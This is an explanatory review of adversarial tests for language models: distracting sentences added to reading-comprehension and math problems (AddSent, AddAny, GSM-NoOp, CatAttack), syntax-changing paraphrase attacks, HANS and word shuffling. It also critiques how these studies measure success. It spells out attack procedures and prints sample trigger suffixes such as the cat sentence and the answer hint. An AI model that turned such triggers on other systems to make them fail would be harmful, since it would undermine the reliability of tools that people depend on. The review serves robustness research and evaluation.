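*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tests models for a weakness it calls overstability. An overstable model fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. This is the opposite of oversensitivity, in which a model treats two texts with the same meaning as different, for example by changing its verdict when "spotless" replaces "perfect".

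### A sentence that nearly answers the question

Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, writes a sentence that resembles a SQuAD question and puts it at the end of the paragraph. It has four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with near neighbours in an embedding space. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
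2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. There are 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer, which in this case is "Central Park".
3. Turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and have three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

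AddSent then tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. The variant AddOneSent picks a version at random, so it doesn't need access to the model.

The first step keeps the label correct, because a statement about NBC's foreign business can't conflict with a fact about ABC's domestic business, however similar the wording.

In one SQuAD example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. According to the paragraph, John Elway won that game at age 38. After AddSent added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", an ensemble of BiDAF models changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

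### A string of ten words

Jia and Liang's second method, AddAny, adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most lowers the model's expected score. This is the average score of all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. The top answer's score alone would be a poor guide, because it stays the same until the top answer changes.

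The search needs the model's probabilities and can take thousands of queries per question, but it doesn't need gradients. Each string is made for one question, unlike the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues. A variant called AddCommon doesn't use the question's words.

The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which here measure how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. Match-LSTM is another reading-comprehension model from the same period.

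| Added text | Match-LSTM | BiDAF | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.5 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 45.7 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 34.3 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 41.7 | – |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 4.8 | – |

Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve models that they hadn't used while developing it. Across all sixteen models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and no model scored above 47.

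People lost 13.1 points under AddSent, even though the added sentence isn't supposed to mislead them. Most of this drop comes from scoring each question by the worst result over up to five versions, which gives people up to five chances to make an ordinary mistake. With one version per question, they lost only 3.4 points. When people answered wrongly under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the models.

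The added sentences were also mostly sound. Jia and Liang read 100 of those that had misled the BiDAF group and found one that could count as an answer to the question. Seven had small grammatical faults, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

The questions that the models still answered correctly suggest that the models were matching words. The question shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of the BiDAF group's successes and 21.0% of its failures. The models also succeeded more often on short questions. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, so the sentence it adds has little in common with a short question.

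AddSent's sentences transferred well between models. Match-LSTM scored 32.7 when the added sentences were chosen to mislead the single BiDAF model, not far above the 27.3 it scored when they were chosen to mislead Match-LSTM itself. AddAny's strings transferred much less well. Match-LSTM scored 58.4 with strings chosen for the single BiDAF model, compared with 7.6 with strings chosen for Match-LSTM. AddSent's near-answers seem to exploit a weakness that all these models shared, while much of AddAny's gibberish only worked on the model it was made for.

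Training on AddSent's sentences raised BiDAF's score under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject fake answers it had seen in training, such as "Jeff Dean". A later variant, AddSent-Diverse, generates more varied sentences so that models can't rely on such clues, according to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019).

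### The neighbour's shampoo

Arithmetic problems suit tests of irrelevant text because the answer is a number and it's usually easy to check that an extra sentence doesn't affect it. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one sentence just before the question in each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They used templates to make 58,052 versions and tested two OpenAI models from 2022 on a sample of 4,000.

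In one problem, Maria's soap costs 8 dollars a bar and a bar lasts two months, so she spends 48 dollars a year. The added sentence is about Maria's neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With one style of prompt, the model multiplied 8 by 12 and answered 96 dollars. With another, it took 10 months as the interval between Maria's soap purchases and answered 960 dollars.

The table shows results for the older of the two models, code-davinci-002. A chain-of-thought prompt contains a worked example, so that the model writes out its steps. A least-to-most prompt has the model break the problem into smaller questions first. In the rows marked "majority", the model solved each problem 20 times and only its most common answer counted.

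| Prompt | Original problems | With an added sentence | Problems right in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95% | 72.4% | 6% |
| Chain of thought, majority | 96% | 88.1% | 30% |
| Least to most | 94% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Least to most, majority | 99% | 93.4% | 45% |

The last column is a very strict measure, because the sample has about 40 versions of each problem and a mistake on any of them counts as a failure. A model that was right 98% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 40 versions right on only 45% of problems, since $0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$.

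The middle column is a fairer measure, though part of that drop may not be due to distraction. Shi and colleagues selected problems that at least one of their prompts had solved. Some of those solutions were probably lucky, and any change to the text could have led to a wrong answer.

Accuracy depended strongly on the kind of sentence added. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it was 80.7% when the sentence was off topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on topic. It was also lower when the sentence mentioned someone connected with a person in the problem (68.3%, against 76.6% for an unrelated name). The size of the number in the sentence made less difference.

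Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. In 99.7% of cases, at least one of the 20 attempts in the majority tests was right. So the model could solve nearly every problem despite the extra sentence, but not reliably.

### Five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses added statements that are harder to dismiss. Its GSM-NoOp problems each contain a detail that seems relevant to the calculation but isn't. ("No-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.) In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

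Accuracy fell for every model tested. The largest drop was over 65%, for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, and even o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, declined significantly. (Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.)

To help the models, Mirzadeh and colleagues then put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, with different numbers and no misleading detail, so the model only had to repeat the same steps. This made hardly any difference for some models, but some that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a great deal. Eight solved examples that contained a misleading detail didn't help the two models whose results the paper describes.

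GSM-Symbolic concludes that the models match patterns and don't really reason, but its explanation of the errors supports a weaker conclusion. It suggests that the training problems contained only necessary information. If so, using every number is a habit that almost always works. GSM-NoOp shows that this habit is strong, but not that a model can't work out which numbers matter. Shi and colleagues point out that people have the same habit to some extent, citing psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and even some adults worse at solving problems.

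These are results for models from 2022 to 2024, so the error rates shouldn't be taken as those of current models.

### CatAttack

Shi and Mirzadeh and their colleagues wrote sentences to fit the problem. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that could follow any math problem at all, which makes them universal triggers in plain English. The method is called CatAttack and needs only black-box access. Since reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, the search runs on a cheaper model and hopes for transfer:

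1. OpenAI's GPT-4o adds some text before or after a problem, checks that the problem itself hasn't changed, and revises the addition if necessary.
2. DeepSeek V3, an ordinary language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tries to solve the result.
3. A third model compares the answer with the correct one. If the answer is right, GPT-4o sees what happened and tries again, up to 20 times.
4. The edits that worked go to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company.
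5. People check the edits that also worked on R1 and pick out additions that don't depend on the problem.

Rajeev and colleagues started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong without any edit. The attack made V3 fail on 574 of the remaining 1,618, or 35%. R1 failed on 114 of those 574, or 20%.

The human check reduces this further. Only 60% of the modified problems kept their original meaning, although GPT-4o was told to preserve it. R1 answered about 80% of these differently from the people who worked them out. If these percentages apply to all 114, about 55 were real failures, or 3% of the problems the attack started with. The paper doesn't report how R1 did on the originals, so it may have failed some of these without the added text.

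This step produced three suffixes, which Rajeev and colleagues tested on 225 new problems. They ran each problem six times with and without the suffix. The table shows the model's error rate with the suffix divided by its error rate without it. The second model, Qwen-32B, is smaller and was trained on R1's outputs.

| Added after the problem | DeepSeek R1 | Distilled Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments. | 1.7 | 1.94 |
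| Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives. | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Could the answer possibly be around 175? | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

### Three times a small number

These results don't support two of the abstract's claims. One is that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. According to the table, it had no effect on R1 and a small effect on the other model. The paper's results list the triggers only by number, so the rows above assume that the numbers follow the order in which the paper introduces them. If that assumption is wrong, the results still don't support the claim, because no single trigger more than doubled either model's errors.

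The other claim is an increase of more than 300% in wrong answers. An error rate that triples has increased by 200%.

R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about three errors to about ten on 225 problems. The distilled model's rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reported that simple phrases like the cat sentence triple error rates, but did not mention that the rates started low or that tripling them took all three suffixes.

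The combined figure has a more serious problem, the same one that made people look bad under AddSent. It counts a problem as failed if any of the three suffixes led to a wrong answer, so the model has three chances to fail. Suppose the suffixes had no effect at all and R1 made random errors on 1.5% of its attempts. The share of problems with at least one error in three attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

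which is almost exactly the reported 4.5%. The same calculation for the distilled model gives 8.2%, slightly more than the reported 8.0%.

This doesn't prove the suffixes are harmless. A model's errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, and if they do here, three harmless attempts would produce fewer than 4.4% failures. Two of the suffixes also raised R1's errors when tested alone. The 1.5% comes from ten runs per problem, but the paper doesn't explain how it combined them. If it counted a problem as wrong when any of the ten runs failed, the baseline had more chances to fail than the attack did, and the comparison understates the effect. Running each unedited problem three times and counting failures the same way would settle this.

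### Was the added text irrelevant?

One of the paper's examples raises a different doubt. Kim spends 25,000 dollars to open a shop and 1,500 a month to run it, and takes ten months to earn back the opening cost. Her monthly revenue must be 25,000 / 10 + 1,500 = 4,000 dollars. When the advice about saving 20% of your earnings was added to the end of the problem, V3 answered 4,625.

This answer would be right if Kim had to put 20% of her profit aside. She would then need a profit of 3,125 dollars a month to have 2,500 left over, and 3,125 + 1,500 = 4,625. V3 seems to have treated the advice as a condition. It probably shouldn't have, but that isn't absurd in a problem about a shop's income. The same sentence would be plainly irrelevant after a problem about triangles.

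The suffix "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" is relevant to any problem because it hints at the answer. Without the suffix, R1 correctly found a length of 61 in one geometry problem. With it, R1 reached 94, ran into contradictions, and then settled on 175 because the problem had suggested it. This is an error, but deferring to a hint is a different weakness from failing to ignore an irrelevant fact about cats.

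Another example seems to have its numbers reversed. Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's equals a quarter of Bob's, so Bob weighs 160 pounds. The paper shows the model's answer changing from 171.43 to 160 when the suffix suggests 175, which would mean the suffix corrected a mistake. More likely, the suffix changed the answer from 160 to 171.43.

R1's results fit the pattern that Shi and colleagues found with much older models. The cat sentence, which is unrelated to nearly every problem, had no effect on R1. The savings advice, which contains a percentage, and the hint, which contains a possible answer, both hurt its performance somewhat.

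### Longer answers

The suffixes also made models write more, which takes extra time and money even when the answer is right. For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, the paper gives figures for length but not for errors. This table shows how often an answer exceeded a given multiple of its original length.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |
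| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

On the geometry problem with the hint, R1's output grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. But the length of a reasoning model's output varies between runs on the same problem. Some of these answers would have been much longer on a second run without any suffix, and the paper doesn't report how many, so the figures are upper estimates of the suffixes' effect.

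### Later tests

The numbers above come from the March 2025 version of the CatAttack paper, which Rajeev and colleagues revised that July. *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a news item from the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, describes a larger test with 1,000 GSM8K problems and more models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4. It reports that some models became up to 700% more likely to give a wrong answer, but it doesn't give their original error rates. A 700% increase could mean a rise from 1% to 8% or from 10% to 80%.

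The published code for Collinear AI's *CatAttack* reports "attack success rate" as a ratio of error rates. A rate of 3 means three times as many errors as without the added text. This ratio is easy to confuse with the share of correct predictions that an attack turns into errors.

According to Weights & Biases, telling the models to ignore unrelated statements lowered the error rates but didn't remove the problem. Fine-tuning (further training) made some models more robust, but triggers they hadn't seen in training still worked. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, got better results by training with strong distractors, which helped even on problems unlike those in the training set. They generated each problem from a graph of its quantities so they could control how much irrelevant material went in. They found that this material affected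 both the steps models chose and the arithmetic within those steps.

Added text can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on unfinished sentences such as "In Argentina, people speak the language of". The model's top continuations included "love" and "football", but they shifted to words like "Spanish" when the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia. That sentence doesn't contain the answer, but it makes clear what kind of answer is wanted. Unrelated sentences and random tokens slightly lowered the score of the correct word, except in the version of the model trained to follow instructions. A tester who adds text on the same topic may therefore be measuring the combined effect of a distraction and a hint.

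## What happens when only the sentence structure changes?

A tester can also keep the content words of a sentence and change its structure. Take the made-up sentence "When the film ended, the critic sent the director a letter." Here are four ways to rearrange it:

- Active to passive: "When the film ended, the director was sent a letter by the critic."
- Moved clause: "The critic sent the director a letter when the film ended."
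- Moved object: "When the film ended, the critic sent a letter to the director."
- Paraphrase to a chosen structure: "It was the critic who sent the director a letter when the film ended."

All of these describe the same event, although the last one puts more emphasis on the critic. A program can make the first three changes with grammatical rules. The last one is easier with a model that can write to a given structure.

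### Paraphrasing to order

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) presents such a model, called SCPN. The user gives it a sentence and a template for the new structure. The template is the top two levels of a parse tree, a diagram that divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. For "She drove home", the top level is the whole sentence (S) and the second is a noun phrase (NP, "She") and a verb phrase (VP, "drove home"), so the template is S → NP VP.

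To get training data, Iyyer and colleagues used more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, made by translating the Czech side of a bilingual collection and pairing each result with the existing English version. They ran a parser on the pairs, then trained SCPN to produce one sentence of a pair from the other sentence and the target parse tree. A new paraphrase takes three steps:

1. A parse generator expands the template into a full parse tree, using the tree of the original sentence as a guide.
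2. A second network writes a sentence from the original and the new tree.
3. A filter discards the result if it shares too few word sequences with the original or has too different an embedding.

The first step is necessary because the second network often lost the meaning when given only a template. Even with that step, its sentences matched the top two levels of the target tree only 51.6% of the time.

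Crowd workers rated 100 paraphrases that had passed the filter. They judged 62% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18% not paraphrases. Ordinary back-translation got similar ratings (65%, 17% and 18%).

Iyyer and colleagues then generated up to ten paraphrases of each test sentence and gave them to LSTM classifiers. They counted an example as broken if the classifier labeled the original correctly but got at least one paraphrase wrong. SICK is an inference dataset of short, simple sentences. The last column shows how often crowd workers gave the original label to a sample of the paraphrases that caused errors.

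| Dataset | Paraphrases | Examples broken | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the rate of real failures, which on SST is about 32% for SCPN and 14% for back-translation. Workers probably mislabel some unedited sentences too, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

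SCPN's lead over back-translation may come from the variety of its paraphrases as much as from their syntax. Its ten paraphrases of a sentence follow ten different templates, while the ten most probable back-translations tend to be nearly identical, so SCPN's set is more likely to include a paraphrase that the classifier gets wrong.

One successful edit changed little besides the sentence structure. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the classifier got the second version wrong. Other edits changed more than the structure. In one film review, the paraphrase dropped the opening words "moody, heartbreaking". When SCPN was used to turn "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into a question, it produced "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

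### Building sentences with known answers

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, avoided unreliable paraphrases by writing new sentence pairs from templates. Their dataset is called HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. It tests for three shortcuts that a natural language inference model might use instead of working out what the sentences mean:

| Shortcut | The model assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
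|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They filled each template with 1,000 different sets of words, for 30,000 pairs in all.

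The researchers expected models to learn these shortcuts because they usually give the right answer in MultiNLI, the training set, where 2,158 examples support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. BERT, trained on this data, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS pairs where the shortcuts work, it scored 95% to 99%. On pairs where they fail, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent, although guessing would give 50%. Three older models scored 11% or less on each of the three groups where the shortcuts fail.

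The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so they evidently weren't using the models' shortcuts.

A model that completely ignores sentence structure will pass any test that changes only the structure and leaves the correct answer the same. The passive sentences in HANS reveal this gap in ordinary perturbation tests. BERT correctly answered "entailment" for every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors." A tester who only turned active sentences into passives and checked that the label stayed the same might conclude that BERT handled passives correctly. But BERT also answered "entailment" for every pair like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators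 helped the managers", where that answer is wrong.

McCoy and colleagues built the sentence pairs in HANS from scratch instead of editing existing text, so there is no original prediction to compare with and no attack success rate. This approach let them know the label of every pair and keep the sentences plausible. Swapping the nouns in "The student read the book" would give "The book read the student", which a model could reject without looking at the premise, so they chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order. Some of the resulting sentences are still very odd English, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran."

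Even here, the label is certain only because HANS uses two labels instead of three. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, so "neutral" is strictly the correct label for "The actor helped the judge", but many readers would call it a contradiction. Both count as "non-entailment" in HANS.

HANS scores vary between training runs. When *UNMASK* (2026) trained BERT three times, BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs that contradict the shortcut averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% on HANS for Gemma 3 1B, a newer, small language model from Google. A model that always answered "entailment" would get 50%. The Gemma result is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

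### Shuffled words

Shuffling the words of a sentence is a cruder way to test whether a model uses structure. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words within both sentences of each inference pair so that no word stayed in its original position. One hypothesis became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats." RoBERTa labelled the pair an entailment both before and after the shuffle.

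Sinha and colleagues made 100 shuffled versions of each pair. Their headline result is that RoBERTa gave the original correct label to at least one version of 98.7% of the MultiNLI pairs. This sounds damning but proves almost nothing, because a model that picked one of three labels at random would do even better:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{100} \approx 100\%$$

A better figure is the share of shuffled versions on which the model kept the correct label. For pairs that RoBERTa had originally classified correctly, this share averaged 71%. Guessing would give about 33%, so the model was largely insensitive to word order. It was also usually confident when it kept the correct label.

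Whether that is a mistake depends on the right answer for a scrambled pair. Sinha and colleagues argue that a scrambled sentence isn't true or false, so nothing can follow from it and the task is undefined. A reasonable model might label every scrambled pair neutral, or give all three labels equal probability. But readers can often guess the original sentence. Two experts who labelled 200 shuffled pairs matched the original labels 58% and 38% of the time.

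The paper contrasts this with RoBERTa, which was right on all 200 pairs, but only because Sinha and colleagues had picked pairs it got right. The better expert scored 65% on the half whose originals RoBERTa had also classified correctly. That isn't far below RoBERTa's usual 71%, so the model may be doing much the same as a person who guesses from the words.

In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) found that guessing the meaning from the words alone often works, because the words of a sentence can rarely be rearranged to give substantially different information. This held both in ordinary English and in GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that many tasks outside GLUE do require word order. They also found that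 models trained on shuffled text retain some information about the original order, partly because earlier researchers had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, which kept the pieces of each word together.

HANS tests word order more cleanly, because its rearranged sentences are grammatical and have a definite answer. BERT got 0% on pairs such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators."

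Recent reasoning models can also often extract answers from heavily scrambled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models written-out reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and had them extract the answers. The models got between 62% and 90% right when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but less than 3% when the words were replaced with random ones. Shuffling leaves the numbers intact, though, so a model may only have to pick out the most likely one.

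Word order affects language models' internal representations. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly pairs of models represent the same sentences. The score was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received a paraphrase, and 0.22 when it received the words in scrambled order. Scrambling made hardly any difference in the first layer, so sensitivity to order develops in later layers.

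### When a structure belongs to a subject

A model can also rely too much on structure. If questions about geography usually have the same form in the training data, the form itself may prompt a geographical answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" They call a recurring sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template.

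To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open language model, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. They kept the wording neutral, for example "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They then reworded the templates and tested each one on its own kind of fact and on another kind. Here is the accuracy of the largest version, which has 13 billion parameters.

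| Wording of the template | Same kind of fact | Another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| With synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| With antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Using another fact's template lowered scores by 37 to 54 points in the first three rows across the three model sizes tested, and larger models weren't consistently better. Paraphrasing within the same kind of fact affected larger models less, lowering scores by 40 points at 1 billion parameters, 17 at 7 billion and 10 at 13 billion.

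The fourth row counts against the paper's explanation. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough to prompt the answer, random words in the same sequence should have prompted it too, but accuracy fell to 13%. The model evidently depended on the template's words as well as its structure.

The neutral wording also makes a large drop almost inevitable. A sentence stating that a place "shares an established relationship with" something doesn't indicate that the answer should be a country. If that wording always appeared with genres in training, a model is unlikely to answer with a country. So the experiment shows that models can learn to associate a template with a subject, but not how strongly they do so in ordinary training.

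Shaib and colleagues also tested models without further training, using templates from FlanV2, a collection of instructions in OLMo 2's training data. When they used synonyms in the instructions for classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo 2 7B got 85% right with "in-domain" templates and 48% with "cross-domain" ones. GPT-4o got 69% and 36%.

These gaps are hard to interpret because the test counted a template as in-domain for a tweet if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if the model had failed. Rewording a prompt that worked will usually give better results than rewording one that failed, whatever the reason for the failure.

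The samples also look tiny, because GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores on this task (100%, 50%, 25% and 88%) were all multiples of one eighth, and its cross-domain scores were all multiples of one ninth. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since they couldn't confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2.

### Small losses in recent models

Rearranging sentences usually lowers recent language models' accuracy by a few points at most. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their program parses each sentence, checks which of eight rearrangements are possible, picks one at random and has Llama 3.3 70B carry it out. In one question, "Abraham Maslow proposed the idea" became "The idea … was proposed by Abraham Maslow".

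On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, average accuracy fell by 1.6 points after rearrangement and by 7.7 points after synonym replacement. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on surface wording than on abstract grammar. But in the Maslow question, the synonym program also changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which removed information the model needed.

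Their results on SQuAD support this objection. In that test, the synonym program could not change the words of the answer, and the average F1 score fell by 3.4 points with synonyms and 2.7 with rearrangement. The large gap on MMLU may therefore be due more to synonyms distorting technical terms than to how models process grammar.

Two other tests found similarly small effects. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) changed the sentence structure of 1,000 fill-in-the-blank questions, for example from active to passive. The accuracy of its unmodified model fell from 76.2% to 72.3%, and 91.9% of the answers stayed the same. *SCHEDBench* (2026) rephrased scheduling problems and measured the share of constraints that the models' schedules violated. For most models, rephrasing changed this share about as much as rerunning with a different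 random seed did.

A newly learned verb is a harder test. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) taught models and people the invented verb "blorked" using only active sentences. The models were then less accurate with the verb in passive sentences than in active ones, while people did about equally well with both. With familiar verbs, a model may do well partly because both forms appeared many times in its training data.

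### Why these edits are hard to automate and check

A program can try a synonym for almost any word, but a rearrangement has to suit the grammar of the whole sentence. Kostić and colleagues make a sentence passive only if it has a subject and a direct object. They exclude sentences whose main verb is "have", since "She has a car" would become "A car is had by her." They also leave subordinate clauses unchanged. The rules differ between languages, so *Lost in Reordering* (2026) uses separate instructions and examples for changing the voice of Hindi and Malayalam sentences.

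Changing only the structure also leaves much less to search. A sentence may have hundreds of possible word swaps but only two or three natural rearrangements, and gradients can't be used to rank structures as they are to rank words. SCPN chose its templates at random from the 20 most common, without using information from the model under attack.

Even a correct rearrangement can change a sentence's meaning. "Everyone in this room speaks two languages" can be true if each person speaks a different pair, but "Two languages are spoken by everyone in this room" suggests that they all speak the same two. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) tries to prevent such shifts by telling a language model to preserve quantifiers and the scope of negation, and to flag sentences whose voice can't be changed.

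It's also easy to change the words by accident. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested what it calls syntactic variants of prompts that ask a language model to grade texts, and found that the grades often disagreed. But only 38% of the distinct words in a pair of prompts appeared in both, so the result doesn't show whether the structure or the wording caused the disagreement.

The automatic checks for word edits don't work well for changes of syntax. "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" contain the same words, so their word overlap is 100% and their averaged word embeddings are identical. Both are fluent, so a language model's probability score doesn't detect the difference in meaning either. A parser can identify who called whom, but parsers make mistakes, and Iyyer and colleagues traced one of SCPN's bad paraphrases to a parsing error.

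## Does the edited text still have the same correct answer?

Some of the edits described so far, such as triggers that insult a film or deny a claim, may change the correct label, so an attack success rate can count correct answers as errors.

Attack programs can't check whether an edit changes the correct label, so they check something easier, such as whether two words have similar embeddings. Even if that check is nearly always right, many of the attack's reported successes can be false, because the search keeps only the edits that change the prediction. Suppose 1,000 edits to positive reviews pass the check, and 20 of them actually make the review negative. A good classifier might correctly label 18 of those 20 as negative and wrongly label 2% of the other 980 as negative, which is about 20 reviews. The check was right about 98% of the edits, but the attack counts all 38 changed predictions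 as successes, and nearly half of them are correct answers.

### What the automatic checks miss

Opposites such as "good" and "bad" can have similar embeddings. TextFooler's adjusted embeddings reduce that problem, but a word's neighbours are still rarely synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles and looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each. According to WordNet, an average of 0.2 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, one was a synonym in another sense, and about 27 were neither synonyms, opposites nor other forms of the word. Some of those 27 could still be acceptable, since WordNet doesn't list every good replacement. But in one film review quoted by Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, TextFooler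 replaced "riveting" with "baffling".

A single word may have little effect on a sentence encoder's similarity score. TextFooler also checks similarity this way, yet it changed "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" to "a story pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots". BERT's prediction went from 99% positive to 59% negative, which isn't unreasonable given the word "pompous".

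*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) also describes a loophole in TextFooler's sentence check. After each edit, the program compares the text with the previous version rather than the original, so small changes can add up. The minimum similarity of 0.878 allows an angle of about 29 degrees between two embeddings. Two edits in the same direction could therefore take the text about 57 degrees from the original, a similarity of only 0.54. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, without changing the limits, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

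A language model's probability score measures how expected a text is. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?", an example from Morris and colleagues, changes the meaning of Shakespeare's line about a summer's day but is just as fluent. Chiang and Lee found that BERT's 30 most probable words for a gap included hardly more synonyms in the right sense (0.08 on average) than opposites (0.06).

Grammar checkers such as LanguageTool, a free program with thousands of handwritten rules, don't check meaning. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but grammatical. According to Chiang and Lee, LanguageTool also misses most wrong verb forms.

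PWWS uses none of these checks, and its WordNet synonyms often belong to the wrong sense of a word. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend", but not in the sense used in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news articles. Only 20% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, and 75% belonged to another sense. These shares are approximate because a program identified the senses, and such programs make mistakes.

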